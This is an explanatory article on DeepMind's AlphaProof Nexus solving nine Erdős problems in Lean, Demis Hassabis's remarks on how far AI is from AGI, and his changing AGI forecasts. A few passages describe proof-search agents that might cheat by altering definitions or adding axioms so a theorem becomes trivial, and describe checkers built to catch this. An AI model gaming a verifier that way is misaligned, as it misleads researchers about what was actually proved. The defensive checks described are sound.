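# Demis Hassabis, AlphaProof Nexus and whether solving Erdős problems is a sign of AGI

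## What are Erdős problems, formal proofs and AGI?

Erdős problems are questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed, alone or with collaborators. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online catalogue of more than 1,200 of them, which hobbyists and AI companies have used since late 2025 to test AI's mathematical ability. In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaProof Nexus had solved nine problems that were still open. Press reports paired the news with a remark by the company's head, Demis Hassabis, who had said four months earlier that AI was nowhere near artificial general intelligence (AGI).

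Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory. It grew out of DeepMind, a London company that Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. Hassabis is Google DeepMind's chief executive, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with the general range of human cognitive abilities. People disagree about how much of that range a system must cover, and in particular whether it must match the best human minds or only ordinary human competence.

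### Erdős and Bloom's catalogue

Erdős lived out of a suitcase for years at a time, staying with other mathematicians and leaving them problems to work on. He posed the problems in letters and in more than 1,500 papers. He offered cash prizes for many of them, from a token $10 or $25 up to thousands of dollars for those he thought hard or important. Most of the problems are in number theory, the study of whole numbers, or combinatorics, the study of how objects can be combined or arranged and in how many ways.

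Erdős problems are usually short. One of them, which carries a $5,000 prize, is whether every set of positive whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity must contain evenly spaced runs, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, of every length. Understanding the question takes only school mathematics, but even the case of runs of three numbers was unsolved until 2020, when Bloom and his colleague Olof Sisask settled it.

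Bloom, who works at the University of Manchester, started the catalogue in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems had been solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he began with a couple of hundred problems and half expected that nobody else would use the site. He hoped that modern techniques would resolve the obscure problems and leave a core of hard, interesting ones.

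Erdős sometimes wrote ambiguously, so Bloom had to choose the most sensible version of some questions when compiling the list. On the site's page of common questions, Bloom explains that he rewords statements he finds hard to follow, and that a few entries come from other mathematicians whose problems Erdős liked and repeated. He also warns that a problem labelled "open" may already have been solved, because the label means only that he knows of no paper with a solution. In a snapshot of the data from 17 October 2026, charted in Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, the catalogue has 1,221 problems, 576 of them resolved.

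The list attracted people testing AI for several reasons. Nobody had gathered the problems in one place before Bloom. After he did, AI laboratories realised that the list "could effectively be a benchmark", a standard test for comparing systems, the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman told Quanta Magazine. Number theory and combinatorics have also been more accessible to AI than other parts of mathematics. And the problems range from famous to forgotten, so AI was likely to be able to solve some of them despite its very uneven abilities. In August 2025 Bloom added a comment section, where amateurs could post attempts and have specialists look at them. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, commented regularly.

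### Language models and agents

People have mostly used language models to work on these problems. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Further training teaches it to answer questions, follow instructions and work through a problem at length before giving an answer. Gemini, GPT and Claude are the best-known families.

When these models write mathematics, a wrong step reads as smoothly as a right one. An expert has to check the whole argument, which takes a lot of work, because one wrong step can invalidate everything that depends on it. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026), the paper that introduced AlphaProof Nexus, calls the models' unreliability a primary barrier to using them in research.

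An agent is a program in which a language model works in repeated steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Liam Price, a hobbyist who left university before finishing, did roughly the same thing by hand. He asked a chatbot for a solution, gave the solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until he had something that looked workable. An agent runs this kind of loop without anyone copying and pasting. It can also use a stricter checker than a second chatbot. For mathematics, the strictest one available is a proof language such as Lean.

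### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its users write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and its compiler checks every step. A proof written this way is a formal proof. Lean's official tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, has a very small example. It assumes that two statements, p and q, are both true, and proves that "p and q and p" is true:

```
theorem test (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
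  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  apply And.intro
  exact hq
  exact hp
```

The first line is the theorem. It introduces two propositions, p and q, and the assumptions that they hold, named hp and hq. The claim comes after the last colon, with ∧ meaning "and". The five lines below are the proof. Each is a tactic, an elementary proof step, after which the compiler computes which goals remain.

| Step | What it does | Goals that remain |
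|---|---|---|
| (start) | | p ∧ q ∧ p |
| apply And.intro | splits an "and" into its two halves | p; q ∧ p |
| exact hp | proves p from the assumption hp | q ∧ p |
| apply And.intro | splits the second "and" | q; p |
| exact hq | proves q from hq | p |
| exact hp | proves p from hp | none |

When the list is empty, the proof is complete. If someone had written "exact hq" in the second step, the compiler would have stopped with an error message, because hq is evidence for q and the goal at that point is p. An agent can use such a message to correct its next attempt.

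Lean also has a tactic called "sorry", which closes a goal without proving it. If "sorry" replaces the last three steps above, the file still compiles, though q ∧ p has no proof. The Lean community's *Mathlib Manual* describes "sorry" as a temporary placeholder. The compiler warns wherever it occurs, and a separate command shows whether a finished theorem still depends on one, even indirectly. Using "sorry" lets a mathematician or an agent outline a long proof first and fill in the parts later. AlphaProof Nexus starts from a file in which "sorry" takes the place of the whole proof.

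Translating an ordinary statement or proof into Lean is called formalisation, and it can be enormous work. A mathematician writing a journal article can cite a known theorem, but in Lean somebody must already have proved that theorem in code. The shared library, Mathlib, has over 267,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026), but it still has gaps. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, describes an 18-page proof about one Erdős problem that grew to 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that the library lacked.

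### What the check leaves open

A successful check establishes that the proof proves the formal statement, so the reader no longer has to follow the argument. According to Ju and colleagues, the reader still has to make sure that the formal statement and the definitions behind it capture the intended mathematics. Bugs in Lean could in principle cause it to accept a false proof, but Epoch AI expects this to be exceedingly rare.

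Deliberate or accidental cheating is a more practical worry, since a program searching for code that compiles might alter a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a checker for this in *FrontierMath Erdős*. It compares the submitted theorem, and every definition it depends on, with a trusted copy, and rejects any proof that still contains "sorry".

A checker of this sort cannot verify that the trusted copy was right to begin with. A formal statement that doesn't match what the mathematician meant is called a misformalisation, and even small conventions can cause one. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, while many problems in number theory tacitly start at 1, so a careless translation may have a counterexample at 0 that is irrelevant to the intended problem.

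Sometimes the original English is ambiguous. Part (i) of Erdős problem 741 concerns a set A of whole numbers and all the sums of two members of A. These sums are assumed to have positive density, which means roughly that they fill a fixed share of the whole numbers. The question is whether A can be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. For some sets, the share never settles down as one counts higher, and mathematicians then often use the "upper density", the highest level to which the share keeps returning. AlphaProof Nexus showed that the answer is no if density means the exact, settled share, and yes if it means upper density. Adamczewski and Bloom add that a third reading, with lower density, was still open when they wrote. Lean correctly accepted both proofs because they answer different questions, but people who know the subject have to judge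 which question Erdős had in mind.

### From olympiad problems to open ones

Lean became widely known in AI through a school competition. In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) announced that two of its systems had together scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. The other system, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean and combined a language model with reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial, error and reward that the company had earlier used for board games. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the later paper on the system, notes that the medal-level score took several days of computation; human contestants get nine hours.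 A year after the announcement, Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard writing in ordinary language rather than Lean.

Olympiad problems have known solutions, so the organisers can mark an answer against them. With an open problem, it may not be clear that the problem is still open, and the first claims about Erdős problems failed for this reason. In October 2025 OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved several, but the model had found solutions already in print. Bloom called the claim a "dramatic misrepresentation", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. The searching was still valuable. Mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke had used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine problems and partial solutions to eleven more. By February 2026, Scientific American reported, AI tools had helped to move about 100 problems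 into the "solved" column since October, mostly by searching the literature.

Price and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, wanted new solutions. GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts as though the problem were easier. On Christmas morning 2025 Barreto posted a solution to problem 333, which the pair believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January they had a solution to problem 728, on when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier proof. Barreto used Aristotle, a tool from the start-up Harmonic, to check the logic. Tao judged that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt, but noted that the literature contained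 similar results with similar proofs.

Neel Somani soon used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281, which Tao considered perhaps the clearest case so far of AI solving an open problem. That January, a team led by Google DeepMind also described running Gemini on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. The search produced four new solutions and found forgotten ones to nine other problems. Failures were far more common than either, but they seldom made the news. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven started a database to record both successful and failed attempts, and it showed a success rate of one to two percent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

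## What did Hassabis say, and when did he say it?

Hassabis gave a live interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, in the week of 19 January 2026. He spoke to Alex Kantrowitz, a technology journalist who hosts the Big Technology Podcast. The remark that the press mentioned alongside AlphaProof Nexus in May comes from this interview. At the time of the interview, language models had solved only a handful of Erdős problems.

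### The answer at Davos

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Kantrowitz in late 2025 that AGI was under-defined. He said he wished everyone could agree that AI had already "whooshed by" it and was heading for superintelligence, meaning AI that goes beyond human intelligence. When Kantrowitz asked Hassabis whether he agreed, Hassabis replied, "I'm sure he does wish that, but absolutely not." Kantrowitz (2026) published the transcript as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*.

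Hassabis said that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term, because it had always had a scientific definition. His own definition requires a system to have every cognitive ability that humans have, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. In mathematics, the system would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture (a statement that mathematicians believe but have not proved), not only prove an existing one. In physics, it would need to produce a new theory, as Einstein did with general relativity. In art, it would have to invent a genre, like Picasso or Mozart, rather than imitate existing work. He described AlphaFold, the work that won him a Nobel Prize, as solving a problem, which he ranked below coming up with a new conjecture or theory.

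"And today's systems, in my opinion, are nowhere near that," he said. "Doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve." He broke off to say that it was good that people were doing such things, but called it "far, far from" a true invention, or from what someone like Ramanujan could have done. Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) largely taught himself mathematics in colonial India and filled notebooks with original formulas, mostly without proofs, which other mathematicians spent decades supplying. The contrast with a system that answers questions from a list is pointed because Ramanujan is remarkable mainly for the mathematics he thought up.

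Hassabis added physical intelligence as another requirement, since people can also play sports and control their bodies. He thought robots were still well short of that. He expected a system that met all of these requirements to arrive in five to ten years. Kantrowitz objected that many people would call such a system superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans such as Einstein and Richard Feynman had managed these feats with ordinary human brains.

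### The abilities he listed as missing

Hassabis thought AI lacked more than invention. Earlier in the interview, he had said that "one or two more big breakthroughs" might be necessary before AGI, and had named several likely areas.

The first was continual learning. A language model learns during training, and after that its internal settings normally stay the same. It can look up a fact on the web, but this doesn't change the model. Kantrowitz called this limitation "goldfish brain". Hassabis said DeepMind had made progress on this in games, with systems such as AlphaZero, but games are much easier than the real world. He wanted a model that changes as people use it, and said that nobody had yet worked out how to do this.

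He also wanted models to have better memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A longer window would help, but Hassabis thought it would be more efficient to store only the important things, as the brain does.

Hassabis's list also included long-term planning. People will spend four years on a degree to get a better job in ten, he said, whereas AI systems could plan only over short periods. He thought planning in the real world would require a world model, an internal representation of how objects behave and what causes what. He regarded Google's video generator, Veo, as a step towards one. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, adds learning from just a few examples to the list.

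Hassabis conceded that larger versions of existing methods might supply all this, but he leaned towards thinking AI needed new ideas. He was sure that large models would be a key component of AGI either way. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who also spoke at Davos, thought language models could never reach human-level intelligence and that AI needed a completely different approach.

The Erdős results have little bearing on most of these gaps. For example, the agents that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe write down the lessons of a failed attempt for the next attempt to use. This gives the system a kind of memory during a search, but it falls far short of the lasting change in the model itself that Hassabis had in mind.

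### How a January remark became May news

The remark can't have been a response to AlphaProof Nexus. Kahn's Fortune article of 23 January already includes the phrase "nowhere near" and the definition of AGI, and Kantrowitz published the full transcript on 29 January. The paper on AlphaProof Nexus is dated 21 and 22 May.

On 25 May the news site NewsBytes wrote that Hassabis "has clarified" the point, which made it sound as though he had just spoken. The quotation was also circulating on X that day. Valerio Capraro, a behavioural scientist, had posted it without its date and praised Hassabis for having the courage to admit that AGI was far off. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, shared the post. He wrote that it "creates problems" for technology journalist Kevin Roose's view that AGI is near, according to a copy of Marcus (2026), *This creates problems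 for the @Kevinroose narrative that AGI is near*.

The version of the quotation under Marcus's post was also shorter. It began "Today's systems are nowhere near [AGI]", kept the remark about Erdős problems and, after an ellipsis, ended with "I think it's far". Hassabis had said "nowhere near that", just after talking about inventing theories and genres. Replacing "that" with "[AGI]" is defensible, since he had made such invention part of his definition of AGI, and Kahn had read him the same way in January. The ending is more misleading. In the transcript, Hassabis says that solving Erdős problems is "far, far from" true invention, but the shortened sentence seems to be about how distant AGI is. The ellipsis also removed his comment that the work was good.

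Hassabis, who is not an author of the paper, appears never to have commented publicly on AlphaProof Nexus by name. He gave several interviews in the week the paper came out. In the closest remark, on 19 May, two days before the paper's first date, he said that "areas of science and math are being accelerated". Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, reports this as one of several signs of progress and does not mention Erdős. When the journal Science published the work in October, Zhang (2026), in *DeepMind's AI system explores research-level mathematical problems*, gave the research team's views but none from Hassabis.

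Hassabis's January remark still applies to the May results in one sense. If the number of solved problems doesn't matter, nine more shouldn't change his mind. But he made the remark before he could have seen these proofs, so it doesn't show whether he would find any of them inventive.

### What he said in May

His public message that month was much more excited. On 19 May he closed the opening talk at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, by saying that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". The singularity usually means a point when AI begins to improve itself and change accelerates beyond human control or understanding. Hassabis uses the word more loosely. In a conversation at Stanford University that week, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he said he meant the new era that would begin around the arrival of AGI. He chose "foothills" because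 he thought this was only the beginning and much work remained.

The next day, in an interview with Mike Allen of Axios, he forecast AGI for "around 2030, plus or minus a year". When Allen asked how anyone would know it had arrived, Hassabis proposed training an AI only on physics from before Einstein's discoveries and seeing whether it could make them itself. "Today's systems clearly can't," he said, but he saw no reason why future ones wouldn't, according to PCMag's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). So the day before the first date on the AlphaProof Nexus paper, he still said that AI lacked the inventive ability he had discussed at Davos.

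He also spoke to Axios after his appearance. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible. The newsletter version from Axios (2026) calls 2030 his "central estimate". Hassabis attributed the forecast to his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and pointed to the progress of agents. He also admitted to using some terms that were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to start preparing.

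### His forecasts, from 2025 to October 2026

Hassabis had already predicted AGI around 2030 at the previous year's Google I/O, in an interview alongside Google co-founder Sergey Brin, according to Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025). *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a conversation in which he also said AGI was "probably three to five years away".

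At Davos, Hassabis gave two forecasts for AGI within days of each other. In a joint appearance with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, he put the chance of AGI "within the decade" at 50%, Kahn reports. He told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away. If "the decade" ends in 2030, the first forecast is a little more optimistic than the second. Later in the Kantrowitz interview, in the longer version published as *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Hassabis wondered whether the timeline for AI's transformation of the world was "two years or five years", and said that either would be very soon.

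Hassabis was still chief executive of Google DeepMind when he made these remarks. On 5 August he handed over the day-to-day running of the lab and became its chair, as well as chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the role would let Hassabis give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI. In a note to staff, Hassabis described AGI as "close at hand", according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). Altman had gone further the month before, saying in a podcast interview, "We are now, like, in the singularity", as quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

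In October, a Wall Street Journal profile reported that Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

| When | Forecast | Years it implies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Google I/O | around 2030 | about 2030 |
| 2025, another conversation | probably three to five years | 2028–2030 |
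| January 2026, Davos, with Amodei | 50% chance within the decade | even odds by about 2030 |
| January 2026, Davos, with Kantrowitz | five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| May 2026, Google I/O | around 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026, Wall Street Journal | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis said in 2025 that AGI was three to five years away, but in January 2026 he was still saying five to ten. Cheng (2026), in *Hassabis, Shelved by Google, Changes His Tune on AGI*, instead describes Hassabis's estimate as shortening steadily, from five to ten years, to three to five at the start of 2026, to two to three. Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier figures.

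The size of the change therefore depends on which earlier estimate is used. The midpoint of the range he gave Kantrowitz is mid-2033, and the midpoint of his October range is spring 2029, so his estimate moved about four years earlier in nine months. Compared with his usual answer of around 2030, it moved about a year earlier. The second comparison is probably fairer, because he gave that answer both before and after Davos. Even by that comparison, his estimate had changed by October, when his whole range fell before 2030.

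### Can AGI be "nowhere near" and four years away?

Hassabis expressed both views, "nowhere near" and "within four years", in the same interview on 20 May, and they don't contradict each other. The first describes how much today's systems lack, and the second is a guess at how soon someone will supply it. That timing also depends on how fast the field is moving and whether anyone has the right idea, so even a large gap can close quickly.

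His career may have made the combination seem natural to him, because he had more than once seen AI go from hopeless to excellent in a short time. At Stanford he recalled DeepMind's early attempts to teach a program to play the video game Pong from the pixels on the screen. The program couldn't win a single point for what felt like six months, though he said it may have been two. Then it won one, and before long it was winning whole games. He also recalled that when his team took on predicting the shapes of proteins, most people thought a solution was at least ten or twenty years away.

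But progress on those problems could be measured. Pong has a score, and Hassabis said that the protein problem had a clear objective, so his teams could tell whether a change had improved their program. Nobody has a comparable score for how close a system is to inventing a new theory of physics, which makes it much harder to know whether AI is getting close.

*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* makes a related objection to Hassabis's 2025 forecast. He had said that AI systems were "still pretty far away" from the creativity needed to invent the game of Go or come up with relativity, and immediately afterwards gave his estimate of three to five years for AGI. The post calls the missing capabilities "incongruent" with such a short forecast, and points out AI researchers' long record of failed predictions. This doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, but if AGI depends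 on one or two breakthroughs that nobody has made, defending the forecast requires some reason to expect those breakthroughs in time.

The reasons Hassabis gave in May are only indirect evidence about invention, the ability he had in mind when he dismissed the Erdős problems. He talked about agents becoming useful and coding starting to work properly, and told the Stanford audience that several things he had expected later had already arrived. All of this is evidence of faster progress, and it may also bring the breakthroughs closer, since he said coding agents were making engineers much more productive.

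Hassabis also had different aims on the two occasions. In January he was rebutting a rival who wanted to declare AGI already achieved, and in May he was trying to get people to prepare for it. Both aims gave him a reason to use strong language, so neither "nowhere near" nor "foothills of the singularity" is much use as a measure of how close AGI is.

The same distinction applies to Marcus's use of the quotation against Roose. The quotation is good evidence that Hassabis thought the systems of January 2026 fell far short of AGI, but poor evidence that he thought AGI was a long way off, since six days before Marcus's post Hassabis told the audience at Google I/O that it was "just a few years away". Marcus could reasonably trust Hassabis about what current systems can do while doubting his predictions, but then the case against Roose would need an argument that progress will be slow, and the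 quotation doesn't contain one.

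## How did AlphaProof Nexus solve the nine problems?

AlphaProof Nexus uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose language model, to write proofs in Lean. Gemini writes part of a proof, the compiler reports any errors, and Gemini tries again until the proof is complete or the budget runs out. The version that solved the nine problems added many other components to this loop. When the team later removed them, the loop still solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

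### The starting file

Tsoukalas and colleagues took the Erdős statements in their starting files from Formal Conjectures, an open-source collection of research problems written in Lean. In early February 2026 the collection had 353 open statements from Bloom's catalogue, and the team ran the system on all of them rather than picking promising ones. They acknowledge that the collection itself favours problems that are easy to express in Lean.

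Markers in each file show which parts the agent may edit. In some places it may add definitions, proof steps and lemmas, which are smaller results that help to prove the main one. In others it may fill in a value. Erdős often asked questions, so the agent has to supply the answer as well as the proof. A simplified version of the file for problem 125 looks like this:

```
theorem problem_125 :
    answer(default) ↔ 0 < (A + B).lowerDensity := by
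  sorry
```

The symbol ↔ means that the two sides are either both true or both false. The agent replaces "default" with True or False and then has to prove the resulting statement. If it chooses True, it must show that the density is above zero, and if it chooses False, that it isn't. The agent can't change the rest of the theorem, so it can't make the problem easier by rewording it.

### The basic loop

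The simplest version of the system, agent A, works in episodes, each of which is one conversation with Gemini. Gemini receives the file, reasons about it in ordinary language, and then edits it by specifying a passage and its replacement. Lean compiles the file after every edit and sends any error message back into the conversation.

At the end of the episode, a separate program, SafeVerify, checks that the theorem hasn't changed. It also looks for new axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof and that could make anything provable. If the file fails this check, the agent restores the version from before the episode. If the file passes and no "sorry" is left, the search ends. Otherwise Gemini adds a comment to the file about what it has learned, because the next episode starts a new conversation with no record of the old one except the file.

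In its prompt, DeepMind encourages Gemini to study special cases and make full use of its tools, and discourages it from giving up. Unlike Price and Barreto, DeepMind says in the prompt that the problem may be open. It then mentions George Dantzig, who solved two famous problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

Several copies of the loop, which Tsoukalas and colleagues call subagents, can run at the same time. In agent A they share nothing, and all of them stop when one finds a proof.

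### What the larger agents add

The team built three more agents by adding two components to this loop, separately and together.

| Agent | Gemini and Lean | AlphaProof | Shared population of sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| C | yes | no | yes |
| D | yes | yes | yes |

Gemini can write an outline with "sorry" in place of several steps and send those steps to AlphaProof, the company's olympiad system. If AlphaProof proves a step, the proof goes straight into the file. If it proves that a step is false, Gemini needs to change the plan. AlphaProof may also fail to do either. The team ran it in a fast mode, without the extra training on variants of a problem that had helped it at the olympiad.

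The other component is a shared database of sketches, which are files that compile but may still have gaps. In agents C and D, an episode can start from any good sketch in the database, including one that another subagent wrote. This requires a way to tell which sketches are good. Lean can't help much, because it only checks whether a proof is complete, and a sketch with a single gap may be nearly finished or no closer to a proof than before.

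A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore compares seven sketches at a time and ranks them. Its instructions are to prefer a sketch that leaves routine steps open over one that leaves out the central idea. The system converts the rankings into Elo ratings, the kind of score that chess players have, and uses them to choose where the next episode starts. It considers the 64 highest-rated sketches and gives each a score:

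```
score = rating + 0.2 × √(total visits) / (visits to this sketch + 1)
```

Here the rating is the Elo score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a visit is an episode that started from the sketch. After 100 visits in total, a sketch with no visits gets a bonus of 2, while one with nine visits gets 0.2. The system therefore tries new sketches quickly and returns more often to those with high ratings. Gemini also receives two other sketches for inspiration and sometimes an extra instruction, such as to try a completely new approach.

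Agent D, which has both components, performed best on competition problems when the team was planning the project. The team ran it on all 353 statements and stopped each search after 3,000 episodes if it had found no proof.

### Problem 125, step by step

In Problem 125, set A contains the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, 27 and so on). Set B is the same for base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, 64 and so on). The problem is about A + B, the set of all numbers formed by adding a member of A to a member of B.

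A + B contains every number from 0 to 61. The numbers 62 and 63 are missing, because the largest members of A and B below 64 are 40 and 21, which add up to 61.

Lower density, the counterpart of upper density, is the lowest level to which the share of numbers in A + B keeps returning as one counts higher. The question, open since 1996, was whether this level is above zero.

Tsoukalas and colleagues published part of the log of a successful episode. Gemini reasoned for five minutes, concluded that the lower density was 0 and set the answer to False. It then outlined a proof and passed four gaps to AlphaProof, which filled three of them in ten minutes by proving bounds on A, B and their sums. The fourth gap was a lemma stating that the lower density of A + B is 0, which restated the original problem.

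Gemini's next entry describes this lemma as "too monolithic" and proposes splitting it. One new lemma stated that the ratio of a power of 3 to a power of 4 can be as close to 1 as one likes. Another stated that A + B has gaps wherever two such powers are close in this sense. The old lemma then had to follow from these two. After a few more edits, Gemini called AlphaProof again, which proved every remaining step in less than three minutes.

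Gemini didn't always start from the right answer. In an example prompt for the same problem, the answer is False in an earlier sketch, which has three of its five gaps filled, and True in the sketch Gemini is asked to improve.

### Why the density is zero

The finished proof depends on gaps in A + B just below nearly equal powers of 3 and 4. For example, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, about half of 243, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85, about a third of 256. Their sum is 206, so A + B has no members from 207 to 242. When the two powers are nearly equal, the corresponding sum is about five sixths of either power, so A + B has no members in roughly the last sixth of the numbers below them.

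The same pattern repeats at larger scales. Suppose 3ᵏ is the smaller of two nearly equal powers, 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ. One can cut the base-3 digits of any member of A into a top part and the last k digits, and do the same in base 4 for a member of B, keeping the last m digits. The top parts still use only the digits 0 and 1, so they belong to A and B themselves. This means that every member of A + B equals 3ᵏ times a smaller member of A + B, plus a remainder, and the gap limits how many values the remainder can take. For members of A + B below 3ᵏ × N, the remainder is at most

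```
C = (4ᵐ − 3ᵏ) × N + (3ᵏ − 1)/2 + (4ᵐ − 1)/3
```

The share of numbers in A + B up to 3ᵏ × N is therefore at most the share up to N multiplied by (C + 1)/3ᵏ. The last two terms of C come to about five sixths of 3ᵏ. The first term is the cost of the mismatch between the powers, and it could spoil the argument when N is large. But a theorem of Dirichlet guarantees pairs of powers that match closely enough to keep this term small, whatever N is. (The case where 4ᵐ is the smaller power works the same way.)

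The proof only needs to show that for any N, there is a larger number at which the share is at most 99% of its value at N. Repeating this step about 460 times brings the share below 1%, and further repetitions bring it as close to zero as desired. The lower density is therefore zero.

Between these points the share could rise again, so the proof leaves open whether A + B has positive upper density. As with problem 741, the file originally used exact density, and the agent found a proof for that version too. The team then corrected the statement to use lower density, and the agent solved it again.

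### The blocks in problem 12

Part (i) of problem 12 is about infinite sets in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. A set containing 3, 5 and 7 breaks this rule, because 3 divides 5 + 7. Erdős and Sárközy asked in 1970 whether such a set can be dense enough that the number of members up to N always stays above some fixed fraction of √N.

The agent's answer is yes, and its proof builds the set from blocks. Each block consists of numbers between some starting point P and 1.1P, with long gaps between blocks. Each block has its own odd prime. Every number in the block is a multiple of that prime, and every number in later blocks leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by it. The Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one prescribe remainders for several primes at once, guarantees that such numbers exist.

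Take a number a in the block whose prime is 3, and two larger members, b and c, at least one of them in a later block. If a divided b + c, then 3 would too. But b and c each leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, and at least one leaves 1, so their sum leaves 1 or 2. The same argument works for every other block.

If a, b and c are all in the same block, b + c is at most 2.2P and a is at least P, so a could fit into the sum at most twice. The proof rules out b + c = 2a by using the numbers 0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on from problem 125 to choose members such that none is exactly halfway between two others. This step is unnecessary because b and c are both larger than a, which already makes their sum more than 2a, but Lean accepts correct proofs that contain unnecessary steps.

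The blocks are large enough that the set has more than roughly 0.7 × √N members up to N. For part (ii), which requires a much denser set, the agent independently found a similar proof with fuller blocks.

### The results

Agent D solved nine of the 353 Erdős statements, or 2.5%. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original question. One of the nine concerns the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest N for which every way of colouring the numbers 1 to N with two colours contains k evenly spaced numbers of the same colour.

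| Problem | Year | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 1970 | Can a set in which no member divides the sum of two larger ones keep at least a fixed fraction of √N members up to N? | yes |
| 12(ii) | 1970 | Can such a set have at least N^(1−ε) members up to every large N, however small ε is? | yes |
| 26, variant | 1995 | Is there a sequence whose reciprocals add up to infinity but whose multiples, however far one shifts the sequence, have upper density below 3/4? | yes |
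| 125 | 1996 | Does A + B have positive lower density? | no |
| 138, variant | 1981 | Does the difference between W(k) and W(k + 1) grow without limit? | yes |
| 152 | 1994 | If all the pairwise sums of a large set differ, must many of them have no other sum right next to them? | yes |
| 741(i) | 1994 | If the pairwise sums of a set have positive upper density, can one split the set so that both parts keep this property? | yes |
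| 741(ii) | 1994 | Is there a set whose pairwise sums cover all whole numbers but which always loses this badly when split, with ever longer gaps for at least one part? | yes |
| 846 | 1992 | If every finite part of an infinite set of points has a large share with no three on a line, is the whole set a union of finitely many sets with no three on a line? | no |

The nine problems come from seven entries in Bloom's catalogue, since problems 12 and 741 each count twice. The answer to 12(ii) implies the answer to 12(i). Erdős didn't pose the variant of problem 26.

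The team also tried the system on the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number sequences in which contributors record conjectures. Gemini selected 500 of 2,649 open conjectures, leaving out famous ones, and an agent translated them into Lean. A Lean upgrade made eight unusable, leaving 492. To catch bad translations, the team required the agent to prove that each formal definition produced the right first few terms before it attempted the conjecture. The agent proved 44 of the conjectures. One is about the number of subsets of {1, 2, …, n} whose average is a whole number. For n = 3 there are five: {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. A contributor had guessed a precise formula for how this number grows, and the agent proved it. Adamczewski (2026) points out in *OEIS Open* that the public repository contains only 38 of the 44 proofs.

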